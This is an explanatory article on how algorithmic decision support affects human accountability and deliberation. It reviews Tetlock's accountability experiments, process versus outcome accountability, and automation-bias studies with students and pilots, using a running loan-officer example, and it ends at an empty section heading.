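# How algorithmic decision support affects personal accountability and deliberation

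## What it means to answer for a decision, and where an algorithm can enter

Algorithmic decision support is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to the person who formally makes a decision. A bail judge sees a defendant's risk rating before deciding on release. A loan officer sees an estimate of how likely an applicant is to default. The judge or loan officer still signs the decision, and someone may later ask them to defend it.

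Researchers have long studied how expecting to answer for a decision affects the way people make it. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review of 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, reports that accountability has many benefits for the way people decide, along with some harms. When an algorithm is involved, the person who has to answer for a decision may not have worked it out herself. How this affects her depends largely on whom she answers to and for what. She may check less, or give reasons other than the ones that settled the matter, but she may check more if she expects a reviewer to compare her with the algorithm.

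### The parts of an accountability relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is much narrower than the common use of the word for almost anything good about an institution. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but researchers who study algorithms have adopted his definition, including in *Computer Says No* (2021) and *Accountability Capture* (2025). Psychologists usually call the forum an audience, which can be a superior, a court, the public or, in some recent cases, a reviewing machine.

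In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers combine the same parts in one question: who must answer to whom for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences? If a loan officer refuses a baker a loan for a second oven, the officer answers to the branch's credit manager for the refusal. The manager judges it against the bank's lending policy, and can reverse it or mark the officer down at the annual review.

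For Bovens, an arrangement that lacks any one of those parts is not accountability. If the bank only publishes its refusal rates, that is transparency, because nobody in particular has to read the figures and question anyone about them. If the bank sets up its software so that the officer cannot approve the baker's application, that is control, because it directs her conduct in advance without requiring her to justify anything. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and he counts mild ones such as bad publicity or having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

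People account for a decision after they make it, but they anticipate having to do so and adjust. Accountability can therefore change the decision itself as well as the later explanation.

Bovens also describes two complications that matter a great deal when software is involved. The problem of many eyes is that an official answers to several audiences with different criteria. A court asks about legality, for example, while professional peers ask about competence. The problem of many hands is that outsiders cannot work out who contributed what to a decision. An algorithm adds more contributors, since someone chose the data, someone built the model and someone at the bank decided how the staff should use it, and the baker will probably never meet any of them.

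### What accountability is not

Several neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with accountability, and they can come apart in a single case.

Causal contribution means having helped to bring about the result. A clerk who mistypes the baker's income has contributed to the refusal, even if no one ever questions the clerk. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame, and a person can have it without answering to anyone. It usually depends on fault, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) points out that fault presumes free agency, since we blame people for what they could have done differently. Liability means exposure to legal or professional penalties, and the law grades it by whether the person acted intentionally, recklessly or negligently. The bank might be liable for a refusal that the officer has to explain only to her manager.

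Felt accountability is the decision-maker's own sense of having to answer for a decision. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) reviews the research on it and uses a definition in which a person expects an audience who matters to evaluate the decision, and believes that rewards or sanctions depend on the evaluation. The evaluation need never happen. On this view, behaviour is driven by the person's state of mind rather than by formal reporting lines, so an officer whose manager never opens a file may have a full formal duty to answer for decisions but feel almost no accountability.

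Surveys can measure felt accountability. Researchers at Utrecht University's Accountable Governance developed a survey instrument with 2,702 public employees that covers whether people expect to answer for their decisions, whether they regard that as legitimate, and whether they think the person judging them has the expertise to do it. The question about expertise applies fairly directly to decisions made with algorithms. An officer who believes her manager will only check whether she agreed with the software knows she will have to answer for that agreement, but not for her judgement of the baker.

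### Process, outcome and timing

An audience can judge how somebody made a decision or how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) defines pure process accountability as answering for one's efforts, with little regard to results, and pure outcome accountability as answering for results, with little regard to how one achieved them. Most organisations mix the two.

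The case for judging process rests partly on fairness. The officer controls whether she reads the baker's accounts but not whether a supermarket opens across the road, so judging her on defaults rewards luck. Defenders of outcome accountability reply that procedures decay into ritual, and that people who answer only for following them have an excuse for every failure. They also say that pressure for results pushes people to find methods that no rulebook contains. The laboratory evidence tends to favour process accountability, but Patil and colleagues caution that in most of those experiments the participants did not know which procedures their evaluators thought were good. In an organisation with a well-known approved procedure, the easiest way to look careful may be to follow it, even if it is a poor one. When that procedure is to consult the software, agreeing with the software becomes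 easier to defend than overriding it.

In lending, as in bail, wrong approvals are also easier to see than wrong refusals, as McKay (2025) describes in *Who decides?*. Everyone can see the mistake if the officer approves the baker and he defaults, but nobody finds out when she refuses a baker who would have repaid. Outcome accountability therefore applies to approvals but hardly to refusals, and an officer who answers only for defaults always has a reason to refuse. To hold her to account for a wrong refusal, someone has to look at how she reached it.

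A person who learns in advance that she must justify a decision can still change how she makes it. If she learns afterwards, she can change only her explanation, and Hall and colleagues report that people in this position tend to rationalise what they have already done.

### Measuring care, explanation and balance

*Care* means effort and checking. Researchers measure it by how long people take, how much of the available information they open and whether they verify what they are told. In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, for example, participants read 18 pieces of evidence about the head of a bankrupt organisation, nine suggesting mismanagement and nine suggesting the opposite. They could not take notes or go back. The survey software recorded their time, and two researchers counted the items each person recalled correctly and their errors, including arguments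 that were not in the material. The paper acknowledges that time is a rough measure, since people also differ in how long they take for reasons unrelated to effort.

When a machine gives advice, the most important precaution is to check it against other evidence. Automation bias is the failure to do this, when a person relies on the machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it herself. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, trace the idea to research on pilots, which divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it. For example, the software rates the baker a bad risk because of an old debt, and the officer refuses although a letter in the file shows that the baker has paid it off. In an omission error, the person misses a problem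 because the machine did not flag it. For example, the officer fails to notice that the stated income does not match the bank statements because the software raised no alarm.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias, and the difference bears on blame. An officer who never opened the letter shows the weak form, which looks like negligence. An officer who read the letter and still followed the software shows the strong form, and has handed over her judgement. If the file held no letter, the refusal may still be a mistake, but it isn't automation bias, because the officer had nothing to check the software against. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. Researchers therefore cannot establish automation bias just by counting wrong decisions. They also need to know what evidence was available and whether the person looked at it.

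*Explanation* covers the reasons a person gives and whether those reasons are the real ones. Finding out whether the reasons drove the choice is much harder than listing them, and asking the person again won't settle it. One way is to vary something that shouldn't matter and see whether decisions change. In the study of the bankrupt organisation, participants judged its head more harshly when the incriminating evidence came last, though hardly anyone would give the order of the evidence as a reason. Researchers can test the effect of a machine's advice in the same way, by giving a recommendation to one group but not another and comparing the decisions with the written justifications. Tetlock and Mellers make a related distinction between changing what people say they think and changing how they think. An officer who writes "insufficient income" on a file that the score had already settled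 is an example of the first.

*Balance* means weighing the evidence in a case even-handedly and treating people in similar cases alike. Researchers assess the weighing of evidence by the complexity of the reasoning. The bankruptcy study, for example, separated participants who listed unconnected points from those who compared the evidence for and against and explained how they weighed it. To examine equal treatment, the economist Alex Albright compares how judges treat Black and white defendants to whom an algorithm assigned the same risk.

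These measures can't substitute for one another. In the first two samples of the bankruptcy study, people who took longer recalled more and reasoned in a more integrated way, but they did not make fewer errors. The bank could also weigh the baker's case carefully in its letter to him and still approve the florist next door on the same figures.

### Four settings and one refused loan

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes four settings, ordered from least to most reliant on algorithms. In the first three, people decide with no algorithm, with an algorithm's predictions, or with both predictions and recommendations. In the fourth, rules based on an algorithm determine the decision.

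People most often confuse predictions with recommendations. A prediction estimates what will happen. Turning it into a recommendation about what to do requires a value judgement that data cannot supply. Two banks could both put the baker's chance of default at 12%, and one could recommend approving the loan while the other recommends refusing it. Albright finds that adding recommendations changed the decisions of Kentucky bail judges, beyond any effect of the predictions.

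**With no algorithm**, the officer reads the baker's accounts and turns him down. She can explain the refusal because she made the judgement herself, though she may make her reasons sound better than they were. If the refusal looks unreasonable, people will blame her, and perhaps a manager who approved it.

The loan officer now sees a predicted risk of 12%, and the bank leaves the decision to her. She can explain why 12% was too much risk for this loan, but she probably can't explain why the figure was 12% and not 6%. For that, the baker would need to ask the people who built the model. Most of the blame should still fall on the loan officer, because she chose to refuse the loan based on that figure, but the model's builders should share it if the figure was badly wrong.

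Suppose the bank now adds a recommendation to the prediction. It sets a cutoff at 10%, so the screen shows "refuse" for the baker's 12%. The officer can still approve the loan, which would be an override, a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. Several people can now each explain only part of the decision to refuse. The model's builders can account for the 12%, whoever set the cutoff can account for the 10%, and the officer can account for not overriding the recommendation. She can truthfully answer that the system recommended refusal without saying anything about the baker. Albright suggests that when a recommended choice goes wrong, some of the blame passes to whoever designed the recommendation. Refusing was already safer for the officer because nobody sees when a refusal was a mistake, and this shift in blame would make it safer still, whereas if she overrides the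 recommendation and the baker defaults, she bears the blame alone.

**Automated decisions.** Software refuses every application above 10%, and the officer sends the letter. Strictly speaking, this is no longer decision support. The officer can state the rule, but she made no judgement that she could explain, and only the people who wrote the rule can defend it. The baker may well blame her anyway, because her name is on the letter.

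Two further terms describe who decides in practice. In a *human-led process*, a person forms the judgement and the algorithm informs it. In an *algorithm-led process*, the algorithm's output stands unless a person intervenes. Deciding without an algorithm is human-led, and letting a rule decide is algorithm-led. A process that uses algorithmic recommendations can be either, regardless of the official procedure. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes clinicians who kept the final say over what a system suggested, but also workplaces that expected staff to begin from the system's output, where one worker said "the AI recommendation becomes the starting point."

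A decision-support system can also narrow the options a person chooses from. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a safety-critical situation could choose from all six possible actions, or from only four, two or one, with the system greying out the rest as unsafe. When only one action is available, the overseer still formally acts, but it is hard to say what she decides.

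A process can also be human-led for some people and algorithm-led for others. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) analyses a hiring procedure in which software ranks the candidates, a selection meeting discusses those above a threshold and a manager makes the final choice. The software alone rejects the candidates below the threshold, although people formally decide at every important point. If the bank filtered its loan applications this way, the officer could give a full and honest account of every file she handled, but the baker's would not be among them.

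The number of overrides doesn't reliably show which kind of process a bank is running. An officer may rarely override the software because they check every file and find the software right, or because they check nothing. Telling these cases apart requires finding out whether the officer opened the letter about the debt.

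## People who must justify judgments made without a machine

Most of what psychologists know about accountability comes from laboratory experiments that involve no machine. Researchers tell some participants that they will have to justify their judgments to another person, promise the rest that their answers will stay anonymous, and compare the two groups. Philip Tetlock ran many of these experiments, and two he published in 1983 already produced the main findings. Those findings are a baseline for judging what an algorithm changes.

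### Tetlock's experiments of 1983

In one experiment, people gave their views on controversial political issues. Some expected to justify those views to a liberal or a conservative, and others to someone whose opinions they did not know. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, which summarises an essay Tetlock wrote two years later, gives the results. People who knew their listener's politics shifted their stated positions towards the listener's, and their thinking became no more complex. Those who did not kept their positions but thought about the issues in more complex ways, and seemed to be working out what a critic might say.

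"Complex" here refers to integrative complexity, which coders score from 1 to 7 according to how many sides of a question a participant recognises in writing and whether they connect them. On the death penalty, someone who writes only that it is barbaric scores 1. Someone who thinks some crimes deserve it but worries about executing an innocent person scores 3. To score 5, a writer has to relate the considerations to each other, for example by supporting execution only for especially vicious crimes and only when there is no doubt about guilt. The score reflects how evenly a person weighs a question. It doesn't depend on which side they take, and a complex answer can still be wrong.

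In the other experiment, participants read the evidence from a murder trial and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Tetlock varied the order of the evidence because people tend to form an impression from whatever they read first and then interpret the rest to fit it, which psychologists call a primacy effect. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) recount in *Accountability* that participants who expected to justify their verdict remembered more of the evidence and showed no primacy effect. This happened only if they knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict.

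Participants who learned late that they would have to justify their judgments had already taken in the evidence and could no longer read it differently. *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) reports a similar pattern. Participants saw real people's answers to 16 items of a personality test and predicted their other answers. Those who were told before seeing the 16 answers that they would have to justify their predictions predicted more accurately and judged their own accuracy more realistically. Those told after seeing the answers showed no such improvement.

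### Three responses to an audience

Tetlock explained these results by assuming that people want the approval of whoever judges them, with as little mental effort as possible. If they know what their audience thinks, the easiest way to get approval is to agree. If they don't know, they have to criticise their own view to prepare for objections from any direction. If they have already committed themselves to a position, changing it would make them look weak, so they put their effort into defending it.

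Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested all three predictions on 325 people. The participants considered affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some did not expect to justify their opinions to anyone. The others expected to justify them in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or a person they knew nothing about. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue and then marked their opinion on a set of scales. The rest marked the scales first, so they had already taken a position when they wrote. The average complexity of what they wrote was as follows.

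| Participants expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a stand | Thoughts written after taking a stand |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Only participants who faced an unknown audience and had not yet taken a stand wrote clearly more complex notes. Among those who had already taken a stand, people who expected to justify themselves became defensive and wrote simpler, more one-sided notes than people who answered to nobody. Taking a stand in private did not have this effect.

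Participants gave opinions closer to those of the audience they expected. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, participants who had written their thoughts first averaged 4.8 if they answered to nobody, 5.5 if they expected a liberal and 4.4 if they expected a conservative. According to research that Tetlock and his co-authors review, negotiators similarly find it harder to compromise when they must justify a deal to the people they represent, who usually want a tough line.

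However, the effect on complexity was modest. Even the most careful group averaged about 2, which is below the score for plainly stating two sides of a question. The effect also may not be very robust. *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity* (Ploger, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, repeated the central comparison with 185 students and four issues, including abortion and gun ownership. Students who expected to explain themselves to a person with unknown views gave answers that were no more complex than those of anonymous students. They also dropped out more often, which suggests that some people respond to accountability in a fourth way, by avoiding the question.

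Having to defend a past decision can lead people to invest more in it. In an experiment that Fox and Staw published in 1979, decision-makers put the most further resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. The experiment built on a 1976 study by Staw, which suggested that people invest more in a failing course of action if they were personally responsible for choosing it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found only partial support for that result. Personal responsibility may therefore explain less of this behaviour than textbooks suggest, although the replication did not test the effect of a sceptical board.

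### When accountability improves judgment

In 1999 Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research on when accountability improves judgment. They concluded that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they are accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reach a judgment than in any particular result, and have a legitimate reason to ask about their reasoning.

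The murder trial shows why people need to know early that they will have to justify their judgments, and the political experiments show why it helps if they can't guess what the audience wants to hear. Tetlock saw a practical use for the second point in a proposal by the political scientist Alexander George that leaders should have advisers from different parts of an organisation argue opposing cases in a structured debate, and should listen without revealing their own views.

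The audience's interest in accuracy matters because people adapt to whatever their audience rewards. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of forecasters who answer to an audience that likes funny explanations. They would presumably write funnier explanations and forecast no better.

The audience's knowledge matters because a listener who knows little is easy to satisfy. Some of the evidence comes from a task in which people read an essay and judge what its writer believes. They tend to assume that the writer believes what the essay argues, even if the writer had little choice about which side to take. Tetlock and his co-authors note that people make this mistake less when they expect to justify their judgment. The mistake gets worse when they expect only to pass the judgment on to someone who knows nothing about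 the writer, probably because a simple, confident story is easier to pass on.

Whether people see a demand for reasons as legitimate affects whether they treat it as a fair question or an insult. Patil and colleagues point out that small changes of wording can make the difference, such as whether an experimenter asks participants to help the researchers understand why they hold their views or requires them to defend those views. People react badly to supervision that treats them as lazy or incompetent, and someone who resents a question may look for the quickest way to get rid of it.

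Accountability, even to an ideal audience, can correct only some kinds of mistake. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that it helps when people make mistakes because they take too little care or pay too little attention to the evidence. If they make mistakes because they never learned a statistical rule, trying harder won't teach it to them. This may be why accountability made no difference to accuracy in *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction* (2000), an experiment in which 112 people made the kind of predictions clinicians make about patients. Such predictions are generally less accurate than statistical ones, and thinking harder about a case doesn't show people how much weight to give each fact.

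Few workplaces meet all these conditions. A loan officer usually knows her manager's views because the bank has written them down as policy, and the manager is most likely to question her about a loan after the borrower defaults. Tetlock told Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" of accountability make people more self-critical, and that most forms do not improve judgment.

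### Answering for the process or for the result

The preference for an audience that cares about process is based on experiments that compare process accountability with outcome accountability. In 1992 Simonson and Staw studied how to stop people from putting more money into failing projects. Patil and colleagues cite their work as evidence that people do this less when they answer for how they decide than when they answer for how the decision turns out. People judged on results have a reason to keep investing, since success would still vindicate the original choice, but those judged on their method can justify abandoning the project.

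Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) argued that outcome accountability adds pressure without guidance, a bit like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. In their experiments, they asked people for probabilities, which can be assessed for calibration and discrimination. A person is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. She discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen report in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (2017) that process accountability improved calibration in one of these experiments and discrimination in another, but did not improve overall accuracy in either.

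The effect of accountability also depends on the type of task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgments from several clues. Process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability when each clue simply added to or subtracted from the answer, but it had no such advantage when the clues interacted in complicated ways. The paper's explanation is that process accountability improves step-by-step analysis, which people don't use to solve the complicated tasks.

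Hoffmann and colleagues then found no benefit even in a simple task. Their participants learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from the length of the legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots. They judged 25 bugs ten times each and received the correct answer every time. One group also had to explain 20 of its 250 judgments, without warning, well enough for another person to reproduce them. Explanations that worked better gave participants a better chance of winning a €50 voucher. The features' effects on how poisonous a bug was interacted in the first experiment, which had 144 participants, and added up in the second, which had 110. People who gave explanations did not judge more accurately or switch to a different method in either experiment. The only difference was that they were a little less confident on the trials where they had to explain themselves.

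The choice of comparison group may explain the difference. Most earlier researchers compared process accountability with outcome accountability, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with no duty to explain. If answering for results worsens people's judgment, process accountability will look helpful in the first comparison and useless in the second. The design may also have been too weak to show an effect. Participants in every group earned money for accurate answers, so all of them were under some pressure for results, and an unseen reader of 20 explanations is a fairly distant audience.

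Patil and colleagues raise a different doubt about the earlier experiments. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may come from being treated with respect. Participants who answered for their process usually expected an interview about how they had reached their judgments, which suggests that the researchers valued what they had to say. Participants who answered for results often got only a bonus for being right.

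In the longest test of the question, holding people accountable for outcomes worked better than holding them accountable for process. Chang and colleagues followed 1,850 people for ten months as they forecast political and economic events. The forecasters answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All received the same forecasting training, and the researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, for their process or for both equally. Half of the process score was based on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources, and the other half came from outside forecasters' ratings of the written explanations.

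Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a person gives and what happens. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to something that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the group that answered for accuracy scored 0.28, the group that answered for both accuracy and process scored 0.30, and the group that answered for process alone scored 0.33. The accuracy group's lead over the process group grew during the year. The gap between individual forecasters was much smaller, at about 0.02.

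Another group, which was not held accountable for its judgments, did much worse, at 0.41, but this is weak evidence for accountability in general. The researchers recruited that group separately, without random assignment, and gave its members no training or feedback. The comparison between process and outcome accountability is sounder, although it also mixes accountability with feedback. People held accountable for accuracy received an accuracy score about three times a month, while the process group received monthly scores for their methods. Over ten months, the outcome group could see which of their methods worked. Participants in an hour-long laboratory experiment have little chance to do that, and neither do judges or doctors who seldom learn how their cases turned out. The older findings may still be the better guide for them.

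Pressure for results can also change which mistakes people make without reducing the total. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons. The evidence about some countries is ambiguous, so all three will sometimes be wrong. An analyst who expects to be punished for missing a weapons programme will report many that don't exist. The threat of punishment makes her require less evidence before she reports a programme, but it doesn't make her better at interpreting that evidence.

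Patil and colleagues also describe a 1986 experiment in which Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave people an explicit rule for making predictions. Those held accountable for their accuracy followed the rule less, which fits the argument that pressure for results leads people to go beyond set rules. Doing so helps only if a better method exists, and the same condition applies whenever people work with an automated aid.

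### Giving weight to irrelevant facts

Considering more of the evidence is a mistake when most of it is worthless. Tetlock and Boettger showed this in an experiment where 160 undergraduates predicted a student's average grade. Some learned only that the student, Robert, studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also read that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for more than two months. In an earlier test, at least 80% of people had rated each of these details as useless for the prediction. The experimenters told participants that they did not have to use the information, and that they should predict the university average of about 3.0 if none of it helped.

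Irrelevant details pull predictions towards the average, an error that psychologists call the dilution effect. Without accountability, participants who knew only Robert's study hours made predictions 0.58 grade points from the average, and adding irrelevant details reduced this distance to 0.32. Among participants who expected an interview about their impressions, the distance fell from 0.62 to 0.11, so they had almost stopped using his study hours, the only relevant fact. The same thing happened when participants estimated how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

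In their notes, one participant decided that Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability and so of poor grades. Another read his cheerfulness as superficiality. A third thought the sport showed energy, which would help his grades. Accountability had made the participants use more of the information without making them better at telling which parts were useful.

The experimenters had said that the information might be useless, and the most reasonable response to a useless fact is to leave the prediction unchanged. One could defend the participants who changed theirs, because in ordinary conversation people don't mention somebody's tennis for no reason, and someone who expects questions about a file may reasonably assume that everything in it is there for a purpose. A loan officer who has to justify a decision could make the same mistake if the applicant's file contains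 a lot of personal detail.

What people consider relevant also depends on their profession. *Do the Right Thing* studied advertising staff and found that account managers and researchers gave market research more weight in their predictions when they were accountable, while creative staff responded differently. Both groups had the same duty to justify their judgments, but they probably had different ideas of what a good justification looks like.

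### Whether people think differently or only talk differently

A sceptic could say that accountable people only sound more careful. On this view, they hedge, mention the other side and avoid extreme statements because cautious answers are easier to defend, while their private judgment stays the same.

Tetlock and Boettger could test this in the experiment with Robert's grades, because people who were only being cautious would have moved their predictions towards the average in every condition. Accountable participants who knew only the study hours were no more moderate than anonymous ones. When participants also received facts that were good evidence of high or low grades, the accountable ones made bolder predictions, 0.78 points from the average compared with 0.67 for the anonymous ones.

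The timing results are also hard to explain as a change only in what people say. Someone who learns about the interview after reading the trial evidence can hedge just as well as someone who knew beforehand, yet only advance notice removed the effect of first impressions. Advance notice also improved memory for the evidence, and in the personality test it improved accuracy, which hedging alone cannot do.

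Agreement with an audience whose views are known is a more mixed case. In the 1989 experiment, the experimenters told participants that their written thoughts would stay confidential and that their partner would see only the opinion scales. Even so, people who expected to meet a liberal wrote down more liberal thoughts than people who expected to meet a conservative, averaging 2.0 per issue compared with 1.5. Participants also shifted their opinions only if they had time to think first, which surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had assumed that agreeing was a way to avoid thinking. Adjusting statistically for the listed thoughts made the shift smaller but did not eliminate it. Some participants had apparently come to see the issue more as their partner did, and some of the change was probably for show.

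The sceptic has a stronger case when people give their reasons after the judgment. Accountable people who had already taken a stand wrote more one-sided notes than unaccountable people, so asking for reasons at that stage may produce a worse record of the considerations on each side. Better explanations also do not necessarily come with better judgments. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, people who gave fuller explanations were no better at judging the bugs. In the forecasting study, people held accountable for their process wrote the most persuasive explanations. Readers revised their forecasts after 10.6% of these explanations, compared with 8.2% of those by people held accountable for accuracy. But the more persuasive group forecast less accurately, and readers who changed their minds gained no more from its explanations than from anyone else's.

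## Students and pilots in flight simulators

Tetlock's participants read evidence and then gave a judgment, but a pilot has to keep watching the instruments and react within seconds. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues noted in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), which described their first experiments, that nobody had yet established whether accountability improves this kind of performance. Kathleen Mosier worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka was a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. Their group had taken up the subject by 1994, when Heers, Marchioro and colleagues presented *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task*, and later ran parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots.

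### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

The group had assumed from the start that people monitor less closely when an automated system is also monitoring. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested this. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone.

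Half of the students had an automated aid that displayed a message when one of these events occurred and recommended a response. It was right on 88 of the 100 events. It missed six and gave a wrong recommendation on another six, for example by reporting that a gauge was in the red when it wasn't. The experimenters warned students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate, so students could catch every mistake by checking them.

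Students with the aid failed to react to an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Any button press counted as a reaction, even the wrong one, so these omission errors were events that students did not respond to at all. Commission errors were more common, with students following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

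The students with the aid did better overall, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits and their "seductively comforting displays." The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly. Some entries are calculated from Skitka's error counts.

| Type of event | Number of events | Without the aid | With the aid |
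|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Aid missed the event | 6 | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| Aid recommended the wrong thing | 6 | about 6 | 2.08 |
| All events | 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The aid helped students on about eleven events and hurt them on about six. If it had missed ten events and been wrong about ten more, and students had relied on it just as much, the net gain would have disappeared. The total also counts every event equally, although in a real cockpit one missed engine failure could matter more than any number of radio calls made on time.

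Students underrated the aid, so overconfidence in it does not explain why they relied on it. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. The aid also did not free up much attention for other work. Students who had it followed the target no better than those who didn't, rated the task just as difficult, and said they had tried just as hard.

Skitka also asked students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for watching the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors of both kinds. They answered after flying, so some may have been describing how they had behaved. Still, if people make mistakes because they treat monitoring as the machine's job, holding them accountable for it might reduce those mistakes.

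### Answering for the right thing

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy for automation bias in students. Those who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less of the bias. Because the researchers imposed this accountability, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a questionnaire answer about responsibility.

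What the students were accountable for matters, because overall performance and accuracy both suffer when a student misses a gauge or obeys a false message. A student accountable only for following the target would have had little reason to look away from it. One accountable only for reacting quickly would have had a reason to press whatever button the aid recommended, since checking a gauge takes time. A bank could run into the same problem if it held its loan officer strictly accountable for how many files she finished each week, because she would feel very accountable but would probably read fewer letters.

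The 2000 paper traced omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to failing to take in the other information and partly to believing that the aid's judgement was superior. This is close to the distinction that Jovchevski and colleagues later drew between weak and strong automation bias. Accountability can get a student to look at the gauge, but it may not correct a mistaken belief that the aid is more reliable.

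In this simulator the belief was plainly wrong, because the experimenters had said that the gauges were always accurate. Outside the laboratory, people seldom have a source that is certain to be right. A doctor who disagrees with a program may be wrong herself, so following the program against her own reading isn't obviously an error. The reliable gauges make the simulator a good place to detect automation bias, but they also make the right response look easier than it usually is.

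Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that in the earlier research with students, the experimenter acted as an authority figure and was present during the session. People tend to comply with an authority who is nearby, so some of the benefit may have come from the experimenter's presence. An employee whose supervisor works in another building might not show it.

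### Pilots who felt accountable

The pilots' results gave less support to the idea that accountability improves performance. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported how professional pilots handled simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. These pilots were used to "glass cockpits," in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. The researchers varied whether the pilots were accountable, and it made no significant difference to their performance.

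Some pilots reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation. These pilots were significantly more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

In earlier summaries of the research, the abstract of Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) and another summary from that year, the effect is described for people who *perceived* themselves as accountable. These summaries are easy to misread as evidence that imposing accountability worked, partly because the 1996 paper is titled *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*.

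Making pilots feel accountable might lead them to check more, but this study can't show that it would. A conscientious pilot would probably feel accountable and also check her instruments, even if the feeling had no influence on the checking. Good training in cross-checking could also produce both. Checking might even increase the feeling of accountability, because a pilot who has just caught a false message by looking at a second instrument has good grounds for saying that she takes responsibility for how she uses the automation.

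Mosier and colleagues found the link in an analysis they ran after the fact, and researchers who look through enough questionnaire answers will sometimes find a relationship by chance. Their accompanying student experiment showed the same link, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the experiment doesn't rule out conscientiousness as an explanation, since students differ in that too.

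The lack of an effect from assigned accountability is just as hard to interpret. Commercial pilots already answer to their airline, to regulators and to the colleague in the next seat, so having to answer to a researcher may have added very little. Students in a psychology experiment have almost nothing at stake at the start, so the experimenter can change how accountable they feel much more. If the instructions did not make the pilots feel more accountable, the experiment did not test whether feeling accountable makes pilots check more. A proper test would randomly assign pilots to a treatment known to raise felt accountability, confirm that it did so, and measure whether they checked more.

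When the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they often "remembered" cues that they expected to see but that had not been there. For example, if a computer wrongly reports an engine fire, a pilot who knows that a fire normally raises the engine temperature might later recall a high reading, although the gauge was normal throughout. She wouldn't be lying, because her memory would have filled in what usually goes with a fire.

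This seriously complicates process accountability, which depends on finding out how someone reached a decision. If an investigator asks this pilot whether she confirmed the fire, she will sincerely say that she did and give details. People rationalise decisions when they have to defend them, but her error may have occurred before anyone asked her to do so. The investigator would need a recording of what the instruments showed, and ideally of where she looked, to learn that the machine's message was her only evidence of a fire.

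### Two people watching the same screen

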